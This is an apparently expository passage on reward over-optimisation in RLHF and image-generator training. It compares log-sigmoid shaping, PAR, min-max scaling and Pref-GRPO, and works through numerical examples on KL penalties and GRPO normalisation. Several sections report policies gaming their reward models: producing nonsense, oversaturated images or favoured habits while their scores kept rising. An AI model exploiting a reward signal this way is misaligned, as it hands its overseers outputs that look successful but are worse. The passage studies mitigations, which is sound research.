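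If a reply's score rises from 4 to 8 points above the reference, the raw reward rises by 4, but either transformed reward rises by only 0.018. For bad replies, however, the log-sigmoid still rises substantially as they improve, whereas the sigmoid barely rises when a terrible reply becomes slightly less terrible. The log-sigmoid column is also the Bradley-Terry update weight, applied here to the reward model's score instead of the policy's implied difference.

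Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two replies that have a 99% and a 99.9% chance of beating the reference. A person would barely notice the difference. Under a KL penalty with a weight of 1, training on raw scores multiplies the ratio of the second reply's probability to the first's by 10, while training with the log-sigmoid multiplies it by 1.01.

The transformation also changes how separate rewards combine. Suppose one reply has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of helpfulness and harmlessness, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same sum, so an extreme score on one quality makes up for a poor score on the other. Adding log-sigmoids is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first reply and 0.45 for the second.

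The experiments tested the method with PPO on a small PaLM 2 model, using reward models with 220 million parameters. The training data were public comparisons of dialogue, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. A larger reward model and a larger PaLM 2 model judged the results. The transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw one at every KL divergence measured, so a stronger effective penalty can't alone explain the gain.

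The policies trained on raw scores also picked up more habits that the reward models favoured, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. The log-sigmoid needed a separate reference score for each prompt, and did worse than the raw reward when every prompt had the same one. A fixed reference may be far too easy for one prompt and out of reach for another, since reward models learn only differences between replies to the same prompt. Subtracting a reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference.

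### Preference as reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, used the plain sigmoid. Their method, PAR (preference as reward), scores a reply by

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}),$$

where the $M$ reference scores belong to replies from the starting policy. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry function, this is the reply's predicted win rate against that policy, a bounded reward much like the one in IPO.

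They trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 using PPO, on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and compared PAR with raw rewards and seven other remedies. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the results. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2, after one pass through the data and at the checkpoint that did best on a separate test set.

| Reward | After one pass | Best checkpoint |
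|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Standardised by running mean and spread | 0.03% | 69.9% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Average of several reward models' parameters (WARM) | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 (min-max) | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

With raw rewards, the policy's replies turned into nonsense while their scores kept rising. PAR's replies were still good at the end of the first pass. Its lead over min-max was 3.8 percentage points, or 4.4 without the length adjustment, compared with the lead of at least five reported in the paper's summary. In Fu and colleagues' second training pass, the win rates for min-max and WARM fell while PAR's held steady. A single reference reply per prompt worked about as well as ten.

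All the methods reached about the same peak (right-hand column). PAR gave developers much longer to stop training than raw rewards did, but it did not find a better policy. Fu and colleagues expect PAR to over-optimise eventually. A sigmoid never changes the order of two scores, so if the reward model gives a bad reply the highest score, that reply still ranks highest after the sigmoid is applied.

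A bounded reward can make a KL penalty more effective if the penalty is strong enough. An answer with a starting probability of one in a million, as in the earlier example, might be worthless but have a mistaken score of 1,000. Raising its probability to 1% adds about 10 to the average raw reward, but at most 0.005 to the average sigmoid reward when typical replies have a sigmoid reward of 0.5. With a weight of 0.1, the KL penalty for this change is 0.008, which outweighs the sigmoid gain. Fu and colleagues used a weight of only 0.005, which gives a penalty of 0.0004, too small to offset the gain. In their runs, the sigmoid therefore probably slowed the approach to bad replies without removing the incentive to reach them.

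They also compared the reward model's predictions with the judge's verdicts. For methods that transformed the reward, predicted and actual win rates agreed until the prediction passed about 80%, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference. Beyond that, the actual rate dropped suddenly. This supports the claim that the reward model misranks responses at extreme scores.

The success of min-max is harder to explain. Its rescaling is linear, so extreme scores keep their full influence relative to others. Clipping limits extreme scores but failed completely, perhaps because its limits rose with the policy's average score. PAR and min-max may instead help because they shrink the reward while the KL penalty stays the same, which makes the penalty relatively stronger. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate under raw rewards. Dividing the raw reward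 by a constant would test how much of PAR's benefit comes from scale.

Fu and colleagues favour another explanation, that very large rewards make the critic's predictions inaccurate, which destabilises the policy's updates. The critic is a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward and uses as a baseline. Consistent with this, their experiments showed no over-optimisation with GRPO, which has no critic, even when they used raw rewards. With GRPO, PAR was only slightly better than raw rewards.

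Their mathematical case for the sigmoid is weaker. One theorem bounds the variance of the total reward by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, but they trained with $\gamma = 1$, which makes the bound infinite. Another theorem shows that the sigmoid gives the least noisy gradient among rewards with the same expected value. This means that using a win probability directly is better than tossing a coin with that probability, but it doesn't show that the sigmoid is better than a differently shaped function.

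### Win rates as rewards for images

GRPO does not always prevent over-optimisation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained image generators with it and saw scores rise as the images got worse. One reward model led to oversaturated colours and another to unnaturally dark images. They blame GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnifies the tiny score differences between images generated from the same prompt. They call the result an "illusory advantage".

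Their method replaces the scores with win rates. A second model picks the better image in each pair from the group, and an image's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. They report an overall improvement of 5.84% on UniGenBench, a benchmark they built to test how well images follow their prompts, with gains of about 12% on rendering text and on prompts that require logical reasoning.

Win rates do not remove the amplification, however, because the method divides them by their standard deviation too. Four images illustrate this:

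| Score | Advantage from scores | Win rate | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.713 | 1.34 | 1 | 1.34 |
| 0.712 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 0.711 | −0.45 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| 0.710 | −1.34 | 0 | −1.34 |

If both models rank the images in the same order, the policy receives exactly the same update. If the scores were unevenly spaced, the two columns would differ, but win rates would still produce large updates from near-ties. The benefit is therefore more likely to come from a better ranking. Wang and colleagues also argue that when two images are close in quality, judging which is better is usually more reliable than scoring each accurately. Computing win rates from the original scores would separate the effect of the formula from that of the new judge.

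Normalisation can undo a cap on extreme scores in the same way. Suppose three replies score 4, 5 and 6 points above the reference. A sigmoid turns these into 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998, which reduces their spread by a factor of about 125. Dividing by the standard deviation restores the spread, giving advantages of −1.36, 0.36 and 1.00. The raw scores would give −1.22, 0 and 1.22. This may be why PAR made so little difference with GRPO.

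### How far the order of outputs explains the results

If the harm comes from ranking replies wrongly, the shape of the signal should matter little while the ranking is still right. The results for language models are mostly consistent with this. PAR and raw rewards produced similar best checkpoints, and χPO and DPO were about equal after one pass over the data at the usual $\beta$. The large differences appeared later, after the policies had moved further from the reward data. The log-sigmoid is a partial exception, since using it to combine two rewards gave better results even at small KL divergences. In that case it changed the ranking by placing balanced replies above lopsided ones.

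The explanation accounts less well for why policies trained with GRPO over-optimised on images but not on text. GRPO divided small score differences by their standard deviation in both experiments, so this step can't be enough to cause over-optimisation. The image reward models may have had a more consistent bias, or the text runs may have been too short for over-optimisation to appear.

Classifying methods by whether their preference function is bounded does not help either. DPO uses the bounded Bradley-Terry function, but the score it implies has no upper limit, and DPO over-optimised more than IPO. IPO's squared loss is unbounded, but it gives each pair a finite target. Bradley-Terry also gives nearly its largest gradient weight to a mistaken comparison that contradicts a confident, correct ranking by the policy.

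The exponential function, which Pan and colleagues recommend for large or hard routing problems, gives every comparison the same weight, so each one pushes the policy equally hard. If all pairs differ equally in true quality and the reward model orders 70% of them correctly, roughly the test accuracy of the one Fu and colleagues used, the average push is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in the right direction. At 50% accuracy the pushes cancel, and at 40% the average push is 0.2 in the wrong direction. Ranking by tour length is always correct, but a reward model's accuracy may fall below 50% on the policy's latest outputs while staying at 70% on the original test set.
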